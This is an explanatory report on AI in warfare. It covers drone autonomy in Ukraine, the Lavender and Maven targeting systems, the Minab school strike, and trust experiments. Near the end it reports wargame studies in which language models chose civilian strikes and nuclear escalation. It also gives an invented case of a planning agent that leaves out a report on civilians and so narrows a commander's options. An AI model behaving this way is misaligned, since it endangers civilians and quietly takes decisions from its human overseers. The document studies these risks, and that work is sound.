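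Close supervision can also get commanders killed. About 18 months into the war, Jan Kallberg argued in an opinion article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that armies found enemy command posts mainly by detecting their radio and network traffic. An officer who constantly sends detailed orders therefore helps the enemy target the command post. Kallberg argued that splitting a command post into smaller ones only creates more targets. He wanted NATO officers to state their intent and then stay quiet, like a submarine crew.

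Kallberg cites a count of Russian officers killed that included six generals, 72 colonels and 176 lieutenant colonels, and says most died when their command posts were destroyed. The count doesn't establish how they died, and some senior officers were killed after going forward to sort out problems in person. But it is well understood that destroying a command post can kill many officers, and a regimental post can lose a dozen at once.

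He also predicted that commanders would stop watching everything on live video, but that has not happened. Ukrainian headquarters can receive video by cable or through satellite terminals, whose narrow beams are harder to locate than ordinary radio signals, and can place antennas far from the people using them. Officers who keep transmitting by radio near the front are in the most danger. Commanders who can hide their transmissions can still supervise closely until the enemy finds them some other way.

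### What jamming has moved into machines

Jamming has led to the large-scale use of drones that steer themselves through the final approach. Once the link fails, the drone follows the last instruction it received, and nobody can call off the attack. Jamming has also encouraged both armies to test drones that choose their own targets, but people still choose the objectives.

Most of this authority came from pilots, near the bottom of the chain of command. Their superiors can still watch the video, tell them where to hunt and reward them more for hitting some targets than others. Central supervision and machine authority grew together in Ukraine largely because a pilot remained between headquarters and the drone. Without the pilot, commanders would have to put all their instructions into the software before launch. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI could lead battlefield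 decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

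## Gaza and Iran: AI-assisted targeting and human approval, 2023 to 2026

In Ukraine, drones took over part of the decision to attack because jamming cut them off from their pilots. Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran could usually reach their crews, and both governments say that people approve their targets. They used software earlier in the process to help find and list targets, which gave the people approving attacks far more to review. Accounts of both wars describe checks that were too brief, or relied on records too old, to catch serious mistakes.

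### Lavender

Hamas, the Islamist group that governed Gaza, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and Israel responded with an invasion and heavy bombing. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a targeting system called Lavender in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. All six said Lavender had played a central role in the war, according to a Guardian report republished by Ednews. Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, had built it to identify junior members of Hamas and of a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

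Lavender learned from data on known militants, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many of the militants' characteristics they shared (Fortune, 2024). The data also covered some civil defence workers, so the software may have learned to treat their habits as signs of a militant. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list held as many as 37,000 names.

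In the first weeks of the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt these lists. They did not have to find out why the software had chosen someone, or look at the intelligence behind the choice. One source told Abraham that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

The sources said the army knew that Lavender was correct about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. Checking that each target was male would have removed only any women wrongly listed.

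The army could have spent longer checking each name. Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes one person about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it takes about 6,170 hours, or a month's work for 26 officers on eight-hour days. The officers said the checks were short because most people on the list were too unimportant to be worth more time. Commanders were also demanding a continuous stream of targets, according to TRT World.

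### Decisions made before the 20 seconds

Senior officers had decided much about each attack in advance. Two of the sources said that in the early weeks the army allowed them to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant. The army authorised more than 100 civilian deaths in a strike on a senior commander, according to a copy of Abraham's article in the AI Incident Database. These limits changed during the war.

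| Decision | Who made it, by the officers' accounts |
|---|---|
| Whether officers could use the lists without examining the evidence | The army, in a general approval |
| Who was on the list | Lavender, by score |
| How many civilians a strike could kill | The army, in advance, according to the target's rank |
| Whether to approve a particular person as a target | An intelligence officer, in about 20 seconds |
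| When to strike | Officers, after a tracking system called "Where's Daddy?" signalled that the person had gone home |

The limit on civilian deaths could matter more than Lavender's errors. Suppose ten strikes each kill the intended target and 20 other people, or 210 people in all, and the software is wrong about one of the ten targets. A perfect review of the names would prevent one strike and save 21 people. Cutting the limit from 20 civilians to ten would save at least 100. The limit was a maximum, and many strikes may have killed fewer people, but whoever set it probably had more influence over the number of deaths than any officer checking names. Applying the limit also depended on software, because an automated system estimated how many civilians were in a building. Abraham's sources said its estimates were inaccurate.

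In this account, Lavender was formally a decision-support system because no machine ordered an attack. In practice, the software selected most of the individual targets, because senior officers had allowed the junior officers who approved them to accept its selections. Senior officers kept control of the policy, including which groups to attack and how many bystanders could die.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. Nover points out in *Israel’s lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. The military described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

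The two accounts conflict more over how people used the software than over what it was. An officer can use a database that ranks people as one source among several, or treat a high rank as an identification. Records of how long officers spent on each target and which files they opened would settle the question, but Israel has not published any. Fortune could not verify the officers' claims. Six people agreeing on the main points is still substantial evidence, though they may have served in units with unusually poor checks.

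### Maven, from drone video to strike plans

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video for possible militant hideouts. Shabibi (2026) describes an early attack involving Maven in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Most of their surveillance was focused on the compound, but Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor said that he and his two friends were farm labourers on their way home. Both friends died, and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

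Maven correctly detected a vehicle. The commander still had to judge who was in it, and might never have faced that decision without the software. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven has reduced harm to civilians or made targeting more accurate. The Barisha strike can't show that Maven made things worse overall, because commanders without such software have also attacked the wrong vehicles.

The best-known figures for Maven's accuracy come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Air Force Times reports that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The figures are now old, and they measure only object identification, which is one part of targeting. A system could correctly identify a building without detecting that it had become a school.

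The software company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which US forces used in Iran, to combine radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data in a single picture. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the system also identifies the unit best placed to attack a target and proposes weapons and a direction of approach. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that commanders previously had to consult eight or nine systems. They can now choose a target and the means of attacking it by clicking on one screen.

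Since late 2024 Maven has also used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which later lost its Pentagon work in a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. The combined system can sort possible targets by type, rank them by importance and produce a new list from damage reports within minutes. Accounts of Claude's role in the war differ. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to point out places of interest to intelligence officers. The Times account fits better with evidence that planners had chosen many of the first day's targets long before.

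### A thousand targets in 24 hours

The US campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began alongside Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help within 24 hours. One of the strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

One person approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours, without a break, would have 86,400 ÷ 1,000, or about 86 seconds, for each. Longer reviews need more people:

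| Time per target | Total review time | People on duty at all hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 86 seconds | 24 hours | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 7 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 42 |

Keeping seven people on duty at all hours takes 21 people working eight-hour shifts. A command that can launch 1,000 strikes in a day can find 21 reviewers, or even the 126 it would need to spend an hour on each target. But the reviewers would have to know how to check intelligence, and people who could were scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

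The figure of 86 seconds also does not measure how long anyone spent reviewing each target. A radar station or a naval base stays in one place, so analysts can study it years before a war. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials say that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, has built up a list of such targets over decades and that military lawyers examine it. Reviewers would normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. With 48 hours for this review, four people on duty around the clock could spend at least ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets.

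The campaign slowed after the first day. According to the White House, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Three people on duty around the clock could spend ten minutes reviewing each target. But more of the later targets were probably new, with no earlier review to rely on.

An earlier review is reliable only if little has changed since. If one site in 100 changed its use each year, a list of 1,000 sites would have about ten wrong entries a year after analysts checked it, and about 96 after ten years. Reviewing the list for longer in the final hours would not help unless the reviewers looked at newer information.

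### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood in Minab, in southern Iran, beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises reporting by CNN. The Washington Post (2026) found an outdoor play area in Google Earth images from as early as 2017.

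In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry listing it as a military site. The Decoder, drawing on a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes the main database, MIDB, as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late.

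Commanders did have a more general warning in both databases, which stated that staff had to update the information on targets in Iran before using it, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency, citing CNN. Shortly before the war, Pentagon leaders were pressing Central Command and its analysts for targets. The analysts first updated the targets that most threatened US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. They did not get to many of the less urgent targets, including the site in Minab. Some of these less urgent targets had entries that were a decade old.

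Senior commanders approved the strikes anyway. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, by CNN's Cohen, cites two sources who said the commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency". US doctrine also includes target vetting, a separate, optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether Central Command carried it out.

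Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm, another possible check, had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which cites ProPublica. The Pentagon had set up the wider programme in 2022 with about 200 staff and later dismantled most of it.

On the morning of 28 February, after news of the war broke, the school's staff began calling parents to collect their children. At least two missiles hit the school shortly after 11:15. Teachers had moved some pupils into a prayer room for safety, and the second missile struck it. Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian deaths in war, has collected accounts from survivors and families.

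Iranian state media reported 168 dead children and 14 dead adults. In April the local prosecutor revised an earlier total of 168 dead to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus. By October, Airwars had counted at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The last two counts are the most reliable because both are based on lists of individuals and they nearly agree. The totals of 165 to 180 in many American reports probably come from figures Iranian officials gave in the first days.

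### An inquiry without a published result

President Trump at first suggested that Iran had hit the school. But within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's standard damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March and gave it to a general from outside Central Command.

The third stage of the standard assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the relevant images and intelligence, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a strike of such importance. A US official told him that the formal investigation replaced the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. The sources disagreed and said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what the investigators learned from interviews. Commanders were still bombing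 Iran and could have used that information to avoid similar mistakes.

The investigating general submitted a report in April, according to members of Congress. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the inquiry was "coming to an end". In July Trump said he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. Advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, then told staff that the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections, according to a Bloomberg story cited in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). On 26 November O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

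### Human error, or too little checking?

Officials told The New York Times in March that the mistake was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology" and was more likely a human error of a kind common in war. Albergotti agrees, arguing that a site like the base in Minab would have been on the list for years and that the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. Software might have prevented the strike, since it can compare old and new images of a site pixel by pixel. A simple internet search would also have turned up the school.

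Bloomberg later reported that software had played a larger part. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter, describes Bloomberg's findings, though its headline overstates the evidence it presents. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that several failures had contributed, including old intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI under time pressure. Staff used Maven to build and check target lists in minutes, which had once taken hours. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

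Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence on a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests that staff who expected Maven to do this before the war were mistaken, though it doesn't prove that Palantir was at fault. Their mistake resembles automation bias, because they reportedly took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was sound, although two databases carried warnings that it was not.

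The available evidence does not support the claim that AI chose the school. Klare reports that the school was on an "AI-generated target list", but other accounts describe a list that people had made earlier. A July letter to Hegseth from Senator Kaine's office (2026) refers to "preselected lists of targets". The error was in the record before anyone used Maven to plan the strike.

The claim that speed weakened the checking is better supported, although it rests on unnamed officials and second-hand summaries of an unpublished inquiry. Maven made the speed possible, but leaders chose to order a very large first day of attacks and press for targets, and senior commanders set aside the warnings. They could have used the time Maven saved to update more of the old entries. Nobody outside the inquiry can yet say whether the school would have survived a campaign without Maven. Planners might have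 struck fewer targets, or they might have relied on the same list with even less time to check it.

The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which reviewers approved on the basis of faulty databases, is a useful comparison. NATO's campaign was much slower and had no AI of this kind, so faulty records can lead people to approve the wrong target even without it. In both Belgrade and Minab, somebody had doubted the target before the strike. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress in July 1999 that an intelligence officer had questioned the Belgrade target with colleagues beforehand. Before the Minab strike, according to CNN, senior commanders had a further warning in the databases themselves.

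In the Minab case, a reviewer who spent ten minutes on the old record would have learned only that the building belonged to a naval base, but might have found the playground after one minute with a recent image. Approval capacity therefore depends on what reviewers look at as well as how long they have, and software could increase it. If a program compared 1,000 sites with recent images and public maps and flagged 50 for a person to examine at half an hour each, four people could finish the 25 hours of work in a day. This would work only if commanders held back the flagged targets until someone had examined them.

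Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thinks AI that copies existing military work can speed up that kind of error, and that armed forces rarely ask for tools to prevent civilian harm. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, is more worried about the pace of targeting, which leaves operators very little time to confirm that a target is military. He also thinks leaders have mistaken the number of targets hit for progress towards winning. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but the war continued.

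### A false report about a Chinese ship

Software can also mislead leaders about attacks they would insist on deciding themselves. In spring 2026, during the war, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning a response. The report was false, and somebody had used AI to help produce it, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

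Few targets would matter more to a president than a Chinese ship, and Kennedy kept such decisions for himself in 1962. Requiring the president's approval would have given the White House a chance to refuse. But a president who believed the report would have had good reason to act, and might have been less likely than a junior analyst to ask where it came from.

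## Experiments on human approval and on AI advisers, 2023 to 2026

Accounts of the wars in Gaza and Iran disagree about how carefully people checked software output. Experimenters can ask many people to make the same decision, change one feature of the advice, and know beforehand which answers are right. But the tasks in these experiments are artificial, and a wrong answer harms nobody.

People can misuse a machine's advice in two opposite ways. Automation bias leads them to accept bad advice, as the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado did in 2003. Algorithm aversion leads them to prefer their own judgement even when the machine is more reliable. Reducing one can worsen the other, because a crew that learns to doubt everything on the screen will also doubt correct warnings.

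### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from a pictured aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten test rounds, with ten or seven seconds for each answer and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds an adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random. They told participants either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that its testing and training were still under way.

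Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with some knowledge and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the higher rate in the middle group as overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

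About half of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Most participants also had good reason to want help. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, when guessing would have given 2.5. A participant who was guessing would do no worse by following the advice. Better evidence that knowledge of AI helps comes from participants who had done badly in practice. Among them, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as knowledge of AI increased.

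The experiment gives only weak evidence about time pressure. Participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but in those rounds they both had less time and saw less of the aircraft. The time limit also applied to the first identification, whereas an officer approving targets has little time to check the advice.

### Cadets and civilians

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier experiment who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could find the right answer by looking carefully at the picture.

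Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0%. The total includes rounds in which the AI was right. By the study's estimates, cadets followed the AI about 8% of the time when it was wrong, and civilians about 18%.

The cadets got 77% of practice answers right, compared with 52% for the other group, and they knew more about AI. But the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for both. In the adjusted results, neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow bad advice. Kahn and colleagues think military education probably explains the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The difference could also come from the sort of person who goes to West Point, or from changes in the three years between the two surveys, when chatbots became commonplace.

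The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that aversion was much more common than bias. That rejection rate may be too high, because the study appears to have included rounds in which the participant already agreed with the AI. Participants who kept a right answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as having rejected correct advice. The 702 civilians did five easier rounds each, and an AI advised them in about 45% of rounds, which makes about 1,580 advised rounds, close to the 1,592 that the study counted. The finding about wrong advice doesn't have this problem.

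Cadets also changed their answers more often when the experimenters told them the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they were told its testing was unfinished (4.6%). Civilians responded almost identically to both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' behaviour as well-judged trust, and in general soldiers should rely more on equipment that has passed its tests. In this experiment, however, the cadets were trusting the experimenters' description, which had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

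In an army, the command certifies the equipment and trains the crews, so senior officers can make people further down more or less willing to overrule a machine without changing the machine. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if senior officers write standing procedures that tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with those officers and not with the operator's psychology. According to Israeli officers, the army's general approval of Lavender's lists was such a procedure.

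### Approving strikes

A more realistic test used a replica of an AI targeting system that is in use. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers and a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest when a strike would kill many civilians, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

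This is the best evidence against the assumption that soldiers simply obey a targeting machine. But it compares trust in software with trust in people, and a reviewer can trust both too much. Someone who approves 95% of proposals from human analysts and 90% of those from software counts as averse to algorithms by this measure but still approves nearly everything. More detailed explanations made people more willing to act on the software's advice, which is an improvement only if the advice is sound.

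Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations, and worries more about the number of targets than about deference. In the essay's example, a traditional staff might find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system 50 in a day. Reviewers could reject half of the system's proposals and still approve as many targets every four days as the staff finds in a year. Shereshevsky's theory is that armies have often held back partly because they could not find everything the law allowed them to attack, and that software removes this limit even if every review is careful. Shereshevsky says it is still unknown whether armies without such software would destroy much less.

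### What senior officers say they trust

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whose ranks the United States draws its generals and admirals. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, describes a conjoint experiment, in which each person rates a series of imaginary systems whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. The officers rated nine such systems, which differed in purpose, precision, independence, civilian deaths and other respects. Converted to a scale from 0 for strong distrust to 1 for strong trust, some of the average ratings were:

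| Feature of the imaginary system | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Person and machine share control | 0.68 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Lowest precision offered | 0.59 |
| Most civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Full autonomy lowered trust, especially in systems that carry out strikes, but average trust stayed above the neutral point of 0.5. Trust fell clearly below that point only with the largest number of civilian deaths. Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those in which a person and a machine shared control. Whether China or an ally used the same technology made no difference, so there is no evidence in the ratings that fear of an arms race increases trust.

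Rank made little difference, but almost all the respondents were senior officers, so the survey had little chance of detecting a difference between captains and colonels. Lushenko applies the results to strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a war. But the survey question described a new technology that the army uses in battle, and an officer might trust a drone but distrust a program that advises on war aims.

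An officer's trust rating doesn't predict what the officer will do. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Lushenko warned that officers may approve these technologies without trusting them. An officer may use a system they distrust because orders require it or because nothing else is fast enough.

### Why a safe experiment may mislead

Cadets, senior officers and Israeli personnel all responded to information about how good a system was, and none of the groups accepted machines uncritically. That is encouraging, but the experiments differed from war in ways that probably made people more careful than they would be at work.

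In the aircraft test the advice was wrong about half the time, so participants had no reason to relax. A useful military system is wrong much less often, which makes its errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more errors of automation bias when the machine is consistently accurate. An officer who checks 20 names on a list that is 90% correct will on average find 18 correct ones, and may well hurry through the next 20.

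Participants also faced no real consequences for being cautious. No missile crew escaped when they refused an imaginary strike, and no commander was pressing them for the next target, the way Israeli commanders reportedly did in Gaza.

Officers who fear that an inquiry into a mistake would hurt their careers may check the software's recommendations more carefully, or they may follow them because "the system recommended it" is easier to defend than a personal hunch. No experiment described here put anybody's career at risk, so none can show which effect is stronger. The best test would be to insert known false targets into the work of real targeting staff during exercises and count how many they caught. Airport security managers already test baggage screeners in much the same way.

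### Language models at war

Researchers have also tested what AI systems choose when the systems play the leaders. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries through simulated crises. They tested versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all long out of date. Every model escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and models used nuclear weapons in a few games. The study made this kind of simulation popular, but it measured escalation in general and did not examine which targets the models attacked.

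*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted that code to do this. Each model played 30 simulations. In each one, it controlled all six anonymous countries through 14 turns of a crisis that had begun in the air, choosing three actions per country per turn from a menu of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Attacking a dual-use target may be lawful, depending on the circumstances, but deliberately attacking a civilian one is not.

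| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Each simulation has 252 actions, with six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns. Choosing actions at random would produce 42 civilian strikes, so even the worst model chose them far less often than chance. LLaMA still proposed bombing a hospital or a refugee camp once in every 73 actions, a rate that would get a human planner dismissed.

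The models also chose more harmful strikes as the crisis went on. Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian target an expected number of civilian deaths based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average per strike on these targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Wars between people also tend to get more brutal, and it is unclear whether the models were worse because there were no human players for comparison. Drinkall acknowledges this and notes that a menu in which half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression.

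Payne, who argued in 2015 that leaders would not be able to refuse fast-acting machines, ran simulated nuclear crises with GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) scores their moves on a scale where 450 is tactical nuclear use and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. All three models readily made nuclear threats. Claude typically escalated to about 850 but never reached 1,000. Gemini's choices varied much more, and it was the only model to choose all-out war. GPT-5.2 chose 950 in one game and 725 in another, but the simulation's random accidents raised both moves to 1,000.

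Accidents of that kind are a realistic danger, so it is risky to judge an adviser only by whether it recommends the final step. A model that regularly takes a crisis to 850 and stops leaves little room for a misread radar or a disobedient captain, even though it may seem restrained.

None of these studies covers the models that leading companies were selling by December 2026. Payne tested newer models than Drinkall did, but the two games are too different to show whether models have become more or less cautious. Both found that different models behaved differently in the same crisis, and this is likely to remain true of later models. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model for military planning amounts to choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. Procurement officials may make that choice months before a crisis, without thinking of it as a decision about the use of force.

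The simulations are a poor guide to how often such advice would lead to a real attack. The models played governments whose choices took effect at once, while an adviser's proposals go to a person who can reject them. A model may also treat an invented war as a game, in which a bold move harms no one and makes a better story. The real task is harder in one respect, because a target's label can be wrong. Drinkall's menu correctly labelled a hospital, so a model only had to avoid choosing it. The database entry for the school in Minab listed it as a military site, so even a model that never knowingly attacked schools could have recommended attacking it.

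### An adviser that chooses its own sources

An AI agent can also gain influence before it recommends anything, by choosing which sources to search. Richard and colleagues describe a military command by who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what, and they argue that agents change all three.

Suppose a commander asks at 08:00 for three ways to stop missile attacks on a port. The staff's planning agent has 20 sources available but time to consult only five, and it can hand parts of the work to other agents. The details are invented, but the steps follow the paper's reasoning.

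| What the agent does | What changes for the commander |
|---|---|
| Consults satellite images, radar tracks, radio intercepts, weapon stocks and the weather, which locate launchers fastest | Nobody reads a liaison officer's report that a bridge on the launchers' route carries a town's water supply |
| Has one agent plan strikes and another plan supplies, then merges their written summaries | The human planners who would have argued about the bridge never speak to each other |
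| Offers attacks on the launchers, the bridge or a fuel depot | Moving the ships to another port is not among the options |
| Stores its conclusion that the launchers use the eastern road | The next shift may take an inference for something a sensor saw |

At 09:00 the commander chooses the bridge. The log records a human decision, and the agent has not exceeded its permissions. The commander asked it to save time but did not authorise it to decide that the town's water was irrelevant. The agent in effect decided this when it left out the report, and the commander could not correct an omission that nobody had noticed.

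A human staff officer also chooses what to read and can leave out the same report. But the commander knows the officer's habits and deliberately gave the officer that job. Other officers working on the same problem may also have read the report. One advantage of an agent is that it can keep a complete record of its searches. A headquarters could require it to list the sources it skipped, or to check certain ones, such as reports on civilians, before it proposes any strike. Such rules would return some of the choice of what to read to the staff, but would make the process somewhat slower.

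Testing the agent beforehand is difficult. If it consults five sources out of 20, it can choose them in 15,504 ways, before counting the order in which it reads them. Each result affects what it looks for next, so two staffs who give the same system the same problem may receive different plans. It may also behave differently next month because of what it has stored, even if the software has not changed. A test that follows every procedure may therefore show little about how the agent will behave in service. Richard and colleagues recommend narrower promises about what an agent will do, limits that the software enforces, and continued checks after it enters service.

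Their argument rests on a review of 240 published testing practices and about a dozen interviews. They leave how well people can supervise an agent to later work. An experiment on this could give two groups of staff officers the same problem, let an agent choose the sources for one group, and compare the options that reach the commander.

### What the public will accept

Leaders who fear blame also have to consider how voters will react to the use of machines. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries. The survey asked about three lethal and three non-lethal military uses of AI. In each set, the AI supported a human decision in one case, acted with a person in the loop in another, and acted by itself in the third.

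Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as the machine became more independent. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in all nine countries, but the public did not reject military AI as a whole. The strongest predictor of support was a belief that AI is generally beneficial, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for fully autonomous lethal force. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought it too risky for their country to go without it.

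This pattern gives leaders a political reason to keep a person in the approval process, but much less reason to give that person time to check anything. A system like Lavender, whose output an officer approves in 20 seconds, falls into a more acceptable category than a drone that attacks by itself, though it may contribute to far more deaths. The survey can't show whether people would still accept decision support if they knew how brief the approval was.

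It also measured opinion before a disaster. Ipsos collected the answers in January 2026, a month before US missiles hit the school in Minab.

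## Rules on who answers for a machine's attack, 2012 to 2026

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, the first national policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive is an internal order, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's main standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the text does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for UN talks, US diplomats explained that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that the judgement can be about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. An officer who launches a weapon at 09:00 to search a marked area can therefore meet the standard without seeing the truck that the weapon attacks at 10:02.

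CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

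The Pentagon allows autonomous weapons, but three of its most senior officials must approve each one before formal development begins, and a similar group must approve it again before forces can use it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too large for people to handle. The second exemption covers most uses of Aegis and Patriot. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the defense secretary to give notice of such waivers.

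The directive also requires a weapon to complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. If a weapon detects an apparent launcher 300 metres outside its marked area, it may not attack on its own. A semi-autonomous drone that loses its link may not choose a new target, but it may continue towards one that an operator has already selected, as many Ukrainian drones do.

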